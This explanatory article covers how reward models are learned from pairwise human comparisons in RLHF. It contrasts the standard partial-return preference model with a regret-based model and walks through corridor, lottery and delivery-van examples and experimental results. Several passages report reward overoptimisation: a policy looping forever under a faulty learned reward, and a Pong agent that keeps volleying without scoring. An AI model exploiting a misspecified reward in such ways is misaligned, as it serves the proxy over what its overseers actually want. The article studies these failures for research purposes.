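# How learned reward models diverge from what people want, and the case for regret-based models

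## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where it can go wrong

A reward model is a function that gives a number to a piece of behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviour that people like better. Developers fit it to comparisons. A person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the function until its numbers agree with the picks. Developers then use the function as the goal in training an AI system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the day.

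The procedure is attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor write down as a rule. But a reward function can agree with nearly all the comparisons and still lead a system to behave in ways nobody wanted. Explaining how this happens requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards.

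### A walker in a corridor

Picture a corridor with a goal at one end, a wall at the other, and four cells in between, numbered by their distance from the goal. A walker pays 1 for every step until reaching the goal, where the task ends. The walker's cell is the *state*. The two possible moves, toward the goal and away from it, are the *actions*. The *reward* is −1 for each step, whichever way the step goes. (A step away from the goal in cell 4 hits the wall and leaves the walker in place, at the usual price.)

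A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way. A walker who starts in cell 3 and goes straight to the goal gets a return of −3, and one who first takes a step the wrong way and then steps back gets −5. In many tasks, later rewards count for less than earlier ones because each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the return for going straight from cell 3 is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. With a factor of 1, all steps count equally, and the corridor example uses that factor from here on.

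Two more quantities are important later. The *state value* is the expected total future reward from a state when one acts as well as possible from there on. For cell 3 it is −3. The *optimal advantage* of an action is the change in expected total reward from taking that action instead of the best one. In cell 3, a step toward the goal gives a reward of −1 and leads to a cell with value −2. The total is −3, which equals the state value, so the advantage is 0. A step away gives a reward of −1 and leads to a cell with value −4, for a total of −5. Its advantage is −2 because it wastes one step and requires another to undo it.

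| Cell | State value | Advantage of a step toward the goal | Advantage of a step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

The reward is the same for every move in the table. Only the advantage separates the good moves from the bad ones.

### From pairs of clips to a reward function

The corridor's reward is already written down, so it doesn't need to be learned, but nobody has a formula for rewarding a simulated robot's backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the procedure for learning a reward from comparisons the form it still has.

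1. A policy, random at first, acts in its environment, and the algorithm cuts short *segments* out of the record. In the 2017 experiments these were video clips of one to two seconds.
2. A *rater* watches two segments and picks one, or marks them as equally good. If the rater cannot compare them, the algorithm leaves the pair out.
3. Supervised learning fits a reward function, in this case a neural network, to the answers collected so far. This is the *learned reward*.
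4. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect as much of the learned reward as it can. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle goes on.

Step 3 needs a bridge between numbers and choices, since the rater never states a number. That bridge is the *preference model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function gives rise to their comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed that what counts is the *partial return* of a segment, the sum of the rewards within it. Writing R(A) and R(B) for the partial returns of two segments, the probability that a rater prefers A is

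P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. The probability is one half when the sums are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the difference grows.

A rater might compare two three-step segments from the corridor. In segment A, the walker starts in cell 1, reaches the goal with the first step and incurs no further penalty, so the partial return is −1. In segment B, the walker goes from cell 4 to cell 1, for a partial return of −3. The difference is 2, so the formula gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, of being preferred. The formula strongly favors A even though neither walker made a mistake and the one in B only started further away. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*,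 proposed a different preference model, in which the rater judges how far each segment falls short of the best available decisions.

Fitting the reward function means making the rater's answers as probable as possible. This is usually done by minimizing the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the sum, over all pairs, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the current reward function assigns to the rater's answer. If the rater picked A, the pair above adds 0.13 to the loss. If the rater picked B, it adds 2.13, a large loss that the algorithm can reduce by changing the rewards. A reward function that rated the two segments equal would add 0.69 either way.

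Under the plain formula, a mistaken answer is almost impossible once the difference in reward is large enough, but people press the wrong button at a roughly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which would lower the 0.88 to 0.84.

### Where the formula comes from

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it was named after them. Each player has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Replacing each strength with exp(score) gives the logistic formula. Elo chess ratings use a closely related idea.

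The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same form in 1959 while studying choice. He started from the axiom that the relative chances of choosing two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Economists and psychologists call the result the Luce-Shepard choice rule. It is a strong assumption about people. If a rater prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at odds of 2 to 1, the odds for A over C must be exactly 6 to 1.

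The logistic formula describes how scores turn into choices, but it doesn't specify what a video clip's score should be. Christiano and colleagues separately assumed that the score is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues kept the formula but rejected that assumption.

The sum has nevertheless remained the default. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula and loss as the standard framework for learning from preferences, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the Bradley-Terry model as standard for language models. For language models, the segment is usually a single step, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the partial return is the one number the reward model gives the response. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)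 explains, developers often build such a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number.

The early results partly explain why the default remained in use. With 700 comparisons from a human rater per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although their agents never saw the true reward. With about 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, they taught a one-legged robot to do backflips. But when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the learned reward sometimes led the agent to avoid losing points in the video game Pong without learning to score any, so it played endless identical volleys.

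### Scoring a learned reward

The Pong agent's failure was easy to see because Pong has a score. Most experiments on learned rewards depend on a similar measure. The experimenter chooses a *true reward* in advance, obtains comparisons that reflect it, and hides it from the learning algorithm. The algorithm fits a learned reward to the comparisons and trains a policy on that reward. The experimenter then measures how much true reward the policy collects. The *policy regret* is the difference between that amount and what the best possible policy would collect.

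Suppose the learned reward in the corridor is correct for seven of the eight combinations of cell and action, but is +1 instead of −1 for the step from cell 3 to cell 4. A detour from cell 3 to cell 4 and back then has a total learned reward of zero, so both actions in cell 3 look equally good. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability takes five steps on average from cell 3 instead of the three needed, and its policy regret is 2.

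Knox and colleagues rescale such results so that a policy of random moves scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1, and they count anything above 0.9 as near optimal. Random moves from cell 3 take 18 steps on average, so the coin-tossing policy scores (18 − 5) / (18 − 3), or 0.87. The size of an error in the reward is a poor guide to the harm it does. If the faulty entry is +2 instead of +1, every round trip between cells 3 and 4 yields a net gain in learned reward. The best policy under that reward then moves back and forth between the two cells forever, and its true return falls without limit.

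The comparisons in such an experiment can come from a program. Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic rater that always picked the segment with the higher true reward, which let them test the learning algorithm without the inconsistencies of human judgment. They also used paid contractors and scored the outcome by the game's or simulator's own reward, which may not match what the raters wanted. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, human comparisons did clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. The raters' preferences therefore already differed somewhat from the reward used for scoring, though in this case the difference helped the agent.

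Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this test the rollout method and point out that a good learned reward fails it if policy training fails. Knox and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using grids small enough for a computer to find the best policy almost exactly. Gleave and colleagues also point out that a bad learned reward can pass. Suppose a user ranks three places A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the learned reward passes. If the way to A is closed after deployment, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the test covers only the situations the trained policy visits.

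Comparing the two reward functions number by number can mislead, because many differences are harmless. Doubling every reward in the corridor, for example, changes all the numbers but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues devised a distance between reward functions that ignores such differences and can be computed without training a policy. It still requires the true reward for comparison, which they note is rarely available outside benchmarks.

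Nobody has a true reward function for what people want from an AI system, so there is nothing to check a learned reward against. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this is exactly the situation in which their method would be useful, and there they could only have people judge the agent's behaviour against a goal stated in words. Casper and colleagues point out that this check is weak because human approval is both the training signal and the test, so raters are likely to miss the same mistakes in testing that they missed in training.

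Researchers who want measurements for language models therefore use a large reward model in place of people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, because human labels would have been expensive, and then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Aouad and colleagues did the same in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Such experiments can measure precisely how a small model diverges from a large one, but they don't measure how far the large model diverges from what people want.

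### Where error enters

Error can enter this chain at four points. First, raters may not know enough to judge what they see. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Second, the algorithm may misinterpret honest, well-informed answers, either because raters did not have the sum of rewards in mind or because it treats many raters as one person even though they disagree. In the studies that Casper and colleagues collect, agreement among annotators and with researchers ranged from 63% to 77%. Third, the comparisons may not determine the reward function, since quite different functions can fit them equally well, even with unlimited data. Fourth, training favours behaviour that the learned reward overrates, so more optimisation makes any remaining error worse. Past a certain point,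 the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

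## Two short paths with the same total reward

Two walkers each take two steps in the corridor. Walker A goes from cell 4 to cell 2, toward the goal, and Walker B goes from cell 2 to cell 4, away from it. Each step has a reward of −1, so both segments have a partial return of −2, and the standard formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them.

Knox and colleagues opened their 2022 paper with this example, set in a small grid instead of a corridor. They suspected that their readers would favour the path toward the goal. Few readers will disagree, but this is only an intuition, and the team later collected answers from fifty people. Their own preference model scores a segment by its *regret*, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The regret is 0 for A and 4 for B, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with a probability of about 0.98.

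### Where the 4 comes from

In a task with no randomness, the regret of a single step is the most reward the walker could still collect before the step, minus the most it can collect if it takes that step.

regret of a step = V(s) − (r + V(s′))

Here V(s) is the value of the state where the step begins, r is the reward for the step, and V(s′) is the value of the state where it ends. B's first step begins in cell 2, which has a value of −2. The step has a reward of −1 and leads to cell 3, which has a value of −3. The reward and the value of cell 3 add up to −4, which is 2 less than the value of cell 2, so the regret is 2. B's second step begins in cell 3, has a reward of −1, and ends in a state with a value of −4. These add up to −5, which is 2 less than −3, so the regret is also 2. Both of A's steps have a regret of 0.

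| | A: cells 4, 3, 2 | B: cells 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the start state | −4 | −2 |
| Value of the end state | −2 | −4 |
| Optimal advantages | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Adding up the steps makes the values in the middle disappear. For B, with V(2) standing for the value of cell 2, the sum is

[V(2) − (−1 + V(3))] + [V(3) − (−1 + V(4))] = V(2) + 2 − V(4) = −2 + 2 + 4 = 4.

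The value of cell 3 enters once with a minus sign, as the place where the first step ends, and once with a plus sign, as the place where the second begins. The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state of a longer segment, which leaves

regret = value of the start state − (partial return + value of the end state).

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues explained this quantity to raters as an "opportunity cost" in dollars. This cost is the most money a vehicle could have made from the start, minus the most it can make given the route it has taken so far.

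The *regret preference model* puts the two regrets into the same logistic formula as before:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))).

The two terms are in reverse order because less regret is better. For the two walkers, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 0.98.

The start and the end of a segment each matter on their own. If the corridor is lengthened to six cells and both walkers start in cell 3, one can walk to cell 1 and the other to cell 5, so that only the end values differ. If both instead finish in cell 3, one coming from cell 5 and the other from cell 1, only the start values differ. In both pairs, the regrets are 0 and 4. A model that added the end value to the partial return but left out the start value would rank the first pair correctly but score the two segments in the second pair equally. Knox and colleagues tried such a model because they thought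 it plausible that raters pay little attention to where a clip began. The regret model learned from people's answers as well as that model did, or better.

The same problem arises in chess, go and football, where the reward stays constant until the game ends. A clip from the middle of a game therefore has the same partial return whether it shows a brilliant move or a blunder. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to written reasoning. A half-finished solution has not yet received any reward, and readers judge it by where they expect it to lead.

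### A scrape and a crash

When the partial returns are equal, the standard model's worst error is to predict that raters are equally likely to pick either path. When they differ, it can predict that raters will pick the worse behaviour. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the other, a crash is already close when the clip begins, but the car ends up with only a scrape.

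Suppose a scrape reduces the reward by 2, a crash reduces it by 10, and safe driving has a state value of 0.

- **The car heading for the wall** has lost nothing yet, so its partial return is 0. Its end state has a value of −10 because the crash can no longer be avoided. The regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10.
- **The car that escapes** has a partial return of −2. Its start state also has a value of −2, since a scrape was the best anyone could have managed from there, and its end state has a value of 0. The regret is −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0.

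The standard formula predicts a 0.88 probability that a person prefers the car heading for the wall. The regret model predicts a probability above 0.9999 that they prefer the escaping car.

The problem comes from where the clips are cut. If the first clip ran a second longer, it would include the crash and its partial return would drop to −10. The second clip is penalized for a danger that arose before it began. The two preference models should therefore agree when nothing is cut off, and they do in the special case where the task involves no chance, both segments begin in the same state, and both run until the task is over. The shared start value then cancels out and both end values are zero, so only the partial returns matter. In the corridor, a direct walk from cell 3 to the goal has a partial return of −3 and a regret of 0, while a walk with one wrong step has a partial return of −5 and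 a regret of 2. The difference is 2 by either measure, so both models predict the same split among raters.

Showing raters only complete runs from a common start would therefore avoid the problem, but this is often impractical. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, point out that a person can hardly compare hours of driving, and that many short comparisons give more information than a few long ones of the same total length. In some environments, segments also can't be made to start from the same state.

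### Removing luck

In the examples so far, each action had one certain result. The formula for regret stops working when results depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Buying it loses 0.90 on average, so the best decision is to keep the money, and the state value before the decision is 0. Someone who buys a ticket and wins has a partial return of 99. The formula gives this person a regret of 0 − 99 = −99, which is far better than the regret of 0 for someone who sensibly bought nothing.

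Knox and colleagues wanted regret to be zero for good decisions and positive for all others, whatever happens afterwards. They therefore correct for luck by adding the action's actual result minus its average result. The winner has an uncorrected regret of −99 and luck of 99 − (−0.90) = 99.90, so the corrected regret is −99 + 99.90 = 0.90. A buyer who loses has an uncorrected regret of 1 and luck of −1 − (−0.90) = −0.10, so the corrected regret is also 0.90. Both buyers made the same decision, and they now have the same regret, equal to the decision's average loss.

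To write this for any step, let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The corrected regret of the step is

[V(s) − (r + V(s′))] + [(r + V(s′)) − Q(s, a)] = V(s) − Q(s, a).

The actual result, r + V(s′), appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is the optimal advantage of the action with its sign reversed. The regret of a whole segment is therefore the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, and in a task without chance this gives the same number as the shorter formula. (Where later rewards count for less, the discount factor reduces the regret of later steps in the same way.)

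The two preference models have similar formulas, but the standard model adds up rewards and the regret model adds up optimal advantages.

In reinforcement learning, "regret" also has an older meaning, the total shortfall a learner builds up over many episodes of practice. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two meanings in a footnote. Here, "regret" always means the regret of a single segment.

### Good decisions and good results

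Someone might still say that the lottery winner did better than the person who kept the money. In terms of results, that is true. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this kind of judgement as a preference model of its own, based on the *change in expected return*:

change in expected return = partial return + value of the end state − value of the start state.

This is the shorter formula for regret with its sign reversed and no correction for luck. When outcomes don't depend on chance, it ranks segments exactly as regret does. The 2022 paper had already noted that the uncorrected formula would suit raters who judge by what they saw happen, and the later work named it and tested it separately.

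Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery vehicle on a grid with tunnels. The vehicle loses 1 point for every move and gains 50 for reaching its destination. If it enters a tunnel, it comes out of another one at random, and a sheep stands at one of the exits. Hitting the sheep loses 50 points and ends the trip. They compare a vehicle that makes the best available decision with one that gambles on the tunnel and gets lucky.

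A simplified version has only two exits, one with the sheep and one a single move from the destination. The vehicle starts ten moves away, so its state value is 50 − 10 = 40. Driving on by road costs 1 and leads to a cell with a value of 41. Entering the tunnel also costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a cell with a value of 49 or to the sheep (−50). The tunnel's average total is therefore (48 − 51) / 2 = −1.5, which is 41.5 less than the road's total of 40.

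| One move | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on by road | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the tunnel, comes out near the destination | −1 | +8 | 41.5 |
| Takes the tunnel, hits the sheep | −51 | −91 | 41.5 |

The three models predict different choices between the road and the lucky tunnel. Partial return predicts an even split. Change in expected return predicts that nearly everyone will pick the lucky tunnel, because it puts the vehicle eight moves ahead of where it could have expected to be. Regret predicts that nearly everyone will pick the road.

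Taking a tunnel to a random exit is worth the risk when the destination is far enough away. A vehicle that does so has zero regret even if it comes out somewhere bad, but raters who judge by results would score it lower.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) see the regret approach as stronger because its two formulas cover both kinds of judgement, whereas partial return covers only outcomes. But a learning algorithm still has to use one formula or the other, and a rater's click does not show which kind of judgement the rater made. The wording of the question may help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some raters which path reflected better decision-making and others which path they would prefer to start with.

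An algorithm could learn more from both kinds of answer than from either one. The same researchers observe that a judgement of outcomes shows that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while a judgement of regret shows that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

### What the regret model assumes about raters

The regret model keeps the logistic noise of the standard model, along with its weaknesses. Because the model uses only the difference between two regrets, it predicts that raters will confuse a segment with zero regret and one with a regret of 4 exactly as often as they confuse segments with regrets of 100 and 104, which is hard to believe of real people. The figure of 0.98 also depends on the scale of the rewards. If each step had a reward of −2 instead of −1, the best routes would stay the same but the probability would rise to 0.9997. An algorithm has to fit this scale to the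 raters' answers. A regret model doesn't need the noise, however, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked people's answers against a version without it, in which raters always prefer the segment with less regret.

A more serious assumption is that raters can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues concede that this will be less true where raters have less expertise. They compare it to the usual assumption in imitation learning that the human demonstrations a system copies are optimal or nearly so. Raters don't have to calculate regret, but even telling which of two clips has less of it takes some idea of what the best course would have been.

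Assmus and colleagues object that a rater may not know the best policy or understand the environment well enough to find it. They propose a preference model that lies between partial return and regret. It adds the rewards in the clip to an estimate of what the same policy would collect afterwards if it didn't change, so raters need only extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching. If the walkers in the four-cell corridor move at random, they need 14 more steps on average from cell 2 and 20 from cell 4. Ignoring discounting and errors in the rater's estimate, A scores −2 − 14 = −16 and B scores −2 − 20 = −22. The model therefore predicts that raters prefer A with probability above 0.99.

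The objection is fair, but the proposed model also has a gap. It leaves out the value of the start state, so it predicts an even split between the two walkers who finish in the same cell after coming from opposite directions. The support for it as a model of human judgement is also only theoretical. In the robot experiments, a program generated the preferences from the model's own formula, which shows that the algorithm can learn from such answers but not that people give them. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers the related case of raters whose beliefs about the environment are wrong.

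The regret model also assumes that raters ignore luck and give the lottery winner no credit for winning. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and interface design can influence which one they judge. They did not claim that people naturally ignore luck.

### What the standard model has in its favour

Partial return does not require this foresight from raters, and it is much easier to compute because the algorithm doesn't have to estimate what would have happened next or model how the environment responds to actions. Assmus and colleagues reject partial return as a description of people's preferences but still note that it is convenient for training a reward model. Much research also builds on it.

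Regret is awkward to compute because it depends on state values, which depend on the reward function the algorithm is trying to learn. Each time the algorithm adjusts the rewards, the best policy may change, along with every state value and regret. In the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox said the main downside of learning from regret is that it appears to require solving the whole task, at least approximately, in each round of learning.

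As a shortcut, the 2022 paper restricted the reward to a weighted sum of six features of the grid, such as the road surface and the coins. Before learning began, the program calculated how much of each feature each policy in a ready-made collection would accumulate starting from each cell. It could then compute each policy's value for any new guess at the weights by simple multiplication, and it used the best policies in the collection as a stand-in for the best possible policy. The accuracy of the estimate is therefore limited by the quality of the collection. Knox and colleagues report that the method runs more slowly than learning from partial return and that the loss was unstable during training. They also expect that choosing a suitable collection may be difficult in complex tasks.

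They answer that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, began with the same burden, which later methods have reduced. They are also willing to use more computing time if that means asking people fewer questions or learning a reward closer to what people want. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how closely people's answers follow regret.

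## Fifty people compare delivery routes

To find out how closely people's answers follow regret, Knox and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare routes of a delivery van. The van moves one cell at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. The trip ends when the van reaches the destination, which earns 50, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1, and a roadblock costs an extra 1. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, but they at best cancel the cost of the road, so the van can't earn money by driving back and forth over one. If a house or the edge of the map blocks a move, the van stays where it is but still pays for the move.

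The team wanted a task where people easily recognise bad driving but struggle to work out the best driving, because many real tasks are like that. This difficulty makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that raters can tell optimal behaviour from the rest.

The instructions avoided the word "reward". Participants read that the van should make as much money as possible, learned each gain and cost in US dollars, and steered the van through practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They then drove two trips on the map used in the study. After this training, they compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. They could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the team excluded the "can't tell" answers.

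The team also discarded all the answers from 93 of the 143 participants, about two thirds. Of these, 58 did badly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 had at least once preferred a route that hit a sheep to one that didn't. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 comparisons of 1,245 different pairs. Both preference models predict that raters will avoid the sheep, so excluding so many people probably makes both look better without clearly favouring either.

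### Predicting the answers

Unlike the partial return model, the regret model takes into account the values of the start and end states. Knox and colleagues therefore looked at pairs with the same gap in partial return. In one group, the first segment always collected 1 less than the second, and in another, 2 less. If only partial return mattered, raters would split the same way on every pair within a group. Instead, they chose the first segment more often the more it improved the van's state value compared with the second. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups, which is moderate but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

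The team then measured how well each model predicted all the answers. They gave both models the true reward, so they only had to fit its scale. They fitted the scale on nine tenths of the data, measured the cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. They also tried a more flexible model with separate weights for the start value, the partial return and the end value.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
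|---|---|---|
| Guessing (0.5 for every pair) | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The last column is exp(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to people's actual answers. It makes all the models look close to guessing, partly because a few confident mistakes pull a geometric mean down sharply. For comparison, a forecaster who was 74% confident in every prediction and right 74% of the time would have a loss of 0.573. At 69%, the loss would be 0.620.

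No model could have reached a loss of zero on these data. A "same" answer counts as half a vote for each segment, while both formulas divide the whole probability between "left" and "right". The best prediction for such an answer is an even split, which still gives a loss of 0.693. If one answer in five were "same", even a perfect model would have an average loss of at least 0.14. Disagreement between raters adds to this minimum, because some pairs went to more than one person and no single probability can fit two opposing answers well.

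Compared with guessing, partial return lowers the loss by 0.073 and regret lowers it by 0.120. Regret clearly explains more, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained, and some of it may be impossible for any model to predict.

The three fitted weights show that regret overstates how much people consider where a route begins. The weights for start value, partial return and end value would be in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1 if people followed regret exactly, and 0 : 1 : 0 if they followed partial return. The fitted ratio is −0.53 : 1 : 0.94, so people gave the end value almost the full weight that regret predicts, but the start value only about half. For the two walkers in the corridor, the fitted weights give a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers the one heading for the goal, compared with 0.98 under the unscaled regret formula.

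Christiano and colleagues had assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Knox and colleagues added a chance of random answers to all three models and fitted its size to the data, but the losses stayed the same to three decimal places. Occasional random answers therefore don't seem to explain the models' remaining errors, at least among people who had passed the quiz and the sheep test.

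### Fitting the reward when the state values keep changing

These predictions used the true reward. In practice, the algorithm has to find the six weights for features such as brick, coins and sheep from the answers alone. Under the regret model, the state values change with every set of weights the algorithm tries, so the team estimated those values from a ready-made collection of policies.

For each policy, the program stored the *successor features*, which are the expected totals of each feature accumulated by following the policy from a given state.

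In the corridor, the only feature is the number of steps. Starting from cell 3, a policy that goes straight to the goal accumulates 3 steps. A policy that paces back and forth forever accumulates 1,000, given the discount factor of 0.999 that the team used to keep such totals finite. When the algorithm tries a weight of −1 per step, the two policies are worth −3 and −1,000, and it uses the higher figure as the state value. When it tries +1, they are worth about 3 and 1,000, so the state value becomes 1,000. The walk away from the goal has a regret of about 4 with a weight of −1. Neither walk has any regret with a weight of +1, because even the walker heading toward the goal can still turn round before reaching it. A rater's choice of the walk toward the goal is therefore evidence for −1, which makes that choice very likely, over +1, which makes both choices equally likely.

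For the delivery map, the procedure had four steps.

1. The program drew six weights at random from a list of values between −50 and 50, found the best policy for them, and stored its successor features. It stopped once 300 draws in a row had produced nothing new.
2. The team removed every policy that was also optimal under the true reward, so that the algorithm couldn't simply find the right answer in the collection. This left 70 entries.
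3. For each set of weights under trial, the program calculated what every stored policy was worth. It combined the results in an average dominated by the highest one. Unlike a plain maximum, such an average changes smoothly with the weights, which the learning method requires.
4. From these state values it calculated the regret of each segment, the probability of each answer, and the loss. It then adjusted the weights and returned to step 3.

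No stored policy can have a higher value than the best possible one, so the estimated state values tend to be too low. Because the loss was unstable, the team trained for 5,000 passes through the data and kept the weights from the pass with the lowest loss.

### How much data each model needs

Knox and colleagues randomly divided the 1,812 comparisons into equal parts and learned a reward from each part. They then scored the best policy for each learned reward, again counting any score above 0.9 as near optimal.

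| Comparisons per training set (about) | Training sets | Near-optimal policies | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,812 | 1 | Always, with both models | Not tested |
| 906 | 2 | Always, with both models | Not tested |
| 362 | 5 | Always, with both models | 0.043 |
| 181 | 10 | Always, with both models | 0.028 |
| 90 | 20 | More often with regret | 0.007 |
| 36 | 50 | More often with regret | 0.003 |
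| 18 | 100 | More often with regret | 0.076 |

With 181 comparisons or more, the choice of model hardly matters for this task. The regret model still scored higher in 15 of the 18 larger training sets, but both models produced good drivers. The practical advantage of regret is that it needs fewer comparisons.

Better prediction did not always lead to better policies. The model with three fitted weights predicted people's answers best, but the regret model produced near-optimal policies at least as often at every size.

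The advantage is also less certain on other maps. When the team tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same prices, the regret-based model did better at some sizes and about equally well at others. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the team concluded that it could not claim superiority there.

Part of the regret model's advantage doesn't depend on how people judge routes. In another experiment on 100 random maps, a program generated the answers, and each model learned from answers that followed its own formula. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy on 83 maps and the partial return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. So raters who followed regret perfectly would give the algorithm more useful information than raters who followed partial return perfectly.

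The team also trained each model on answers that followed the other's formula. Both did worse, and the regret model trained on partial-return answers did worst. This suggests that the regret model is more sensitive to raters who depart from its assumptions. Knox and colleagues don't find this worrying, because people don't appear to judge by partial return. But the fitted weights show that people don't follow regret exactly either, and the experiment did not test that kind of departure.

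### A second round to help the standard model

For the first round, which supplied 1,437 of the 1,812 comparisons, the researchers chose from nearly 30 million possible pairs and deliberately included many for which the two models predict opposite choices. When they learned rewards from this round alone, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7, far below the 0 that random moves would score.

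They then collected a second round of comparisons solely to help the partial return model. Some of the new pairs compared a route that ended the trip with one that did not. In others, both routes ended the trip but at different moments. The routes that ended early were essential, since removing only the pairs that contained them brought the score back to −12.7. If both routes in every pair have the same number of paid moves, the answers give the partial return model no information about whether moving costs or earns money.

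The main results therefore make partial return look better than it otherwise would, because the researchers had noticed its weakness and gathered data to correct for it. But the drop to −12.7 also depended on which pairs they had chosen initially, so it doesn't measure how badly partial return describes people.

The choice of pairs also affects the prediction losses. Pairs on which the models disagree are the best for finding out which model is right, but they are probably more common in this dataset than among ordinary clips. The gap between 0.62 and 0.57 would be smaller in a dataset where the models agreed more often.

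### What participants already knew

A more basic limit is that the researchers told participants what to want. This gave the researchers a true reward to score against, but the study then tested how people turn a known reward into choices and left open whether people's own wishes take the form of a reward function at all. The training may also have favoured regret. Participants had just learned that the van should earn as much as possible and had driven it to its destination themselves, so they had good reason to think about what happens after a clip ends. Raters who see only the clips might think about that less.

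The van always goes where the driver steers it, so these data cannot show whether people were judging the decisions or the results. The task was also small enough for a computer to find the best policy almost exactly, and the algorithm was given the six features that mattered. All participants had learned the same prices, so their disagreements are little evidence of what happens when raters want different things.

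### Later evidence

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same research group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments, each with a control group whose answers they did not try to influence. In the control groups of the four experiments that used maps without chance, always picking the segment with less regret matched 56% to 73% of the answers, against 49% to 60% for always picking the one with the higher partial return. The group with the lowest figures may not be new evidence, since it closely matches the 2022 dataset in its number of people and second-round comparisons. The other three groups had only nine or ten people each, but one of them judged routes on a space-themed map with different rewards, and regret also matched more of the answers there.

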